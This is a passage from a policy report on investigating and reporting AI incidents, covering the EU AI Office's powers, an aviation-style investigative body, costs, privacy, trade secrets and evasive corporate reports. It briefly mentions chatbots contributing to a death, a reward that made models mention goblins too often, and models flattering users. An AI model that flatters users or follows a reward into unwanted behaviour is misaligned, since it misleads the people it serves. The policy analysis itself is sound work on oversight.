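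The AI Office now has strong powers of this kind. Under the July amendments, it supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large platforms. ChatGPT and Grok fit that description. Its officials can enter offices, copy records and question staff. They can order a company to keep evidence and give access to its systems, and the Office may appoint outside experts. It can fine companies for misleading answers. It can also recover its costs from companies in cases of non-compliance, which partly solves the problem of money.

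These powers are for finding breaches of the AI Act, though, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without its maker breaching the Act. The Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case. It must publish the main content of that decision, but the decision may contain a promise to change the product without any finding about what went wrong.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not punish anyone. It publishes its conclusions, but the law bars claimants from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so they have to prove their case from the underlying facts. A similar body for AI would give other developers a public account of an incident without giving claimants an admission to use in court. It would need engineers who could re-create a fault in a model they did not build, and most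 of those engineers work for the companies it would investigate. It could also examine only a few cases a year, so it would depend on ordinary reports to choose them.

### Costs, secrets and empty forms

Reporting costs both companies and regulators money. A start-up with five employees can't investigate every wrong answer, and officials who must read thousands of reports won't read them carefully. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that initial reports ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the product, the kind of harm and the suspected causes. More expensive analysis can wait until someone decides the incident warrants it.

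Privacy is a more serious objection, because the best evidence about a death may be the dead person's most intimate conversations. A report can usually explain the fault without quoting them. An investigator who needs the transcript can request it under strict access rules, with the family's involvement.

Companies are right to keep some technical details secret. Publishing the exact words that defeat a filter would help attackers, at least until the company repairs it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the causes of most incidents in the earlier sections. OpenAI explained how a reward had led its models to mention goblins too often without publishing the model or the reward's full design. A company can also disclose that it had no test for flattery without giving competitors anything to copy except the idea of such a test.

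The hardest objection to answer is that companies will complete the reports without explaining what went wrong. A lawyer could write "root cause: unexpected user behaviour; corrective action: improved safeguards" for nearly every case in this report, and the form would be complete. Regulators can make this harder by requiring specific claims that could be proved false: how often the failure occurred before and after the repair, which test missed it, and when staff first knew. They would also have to check a sample of the answers against the company's records. Without such checks, a duty to report may produce more of the explanations companies already give.
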